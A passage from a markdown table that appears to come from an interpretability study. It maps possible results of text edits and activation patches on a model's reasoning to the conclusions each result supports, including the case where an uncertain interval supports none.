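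| Text edits have more effect, but patches of the same steps don't | The answer follows the visible text more closely | Neither account of the internal computation, unless the patches work equally well under both prompts |
| The interval for the difference includes both zero and changes large enough to matter | None | None |
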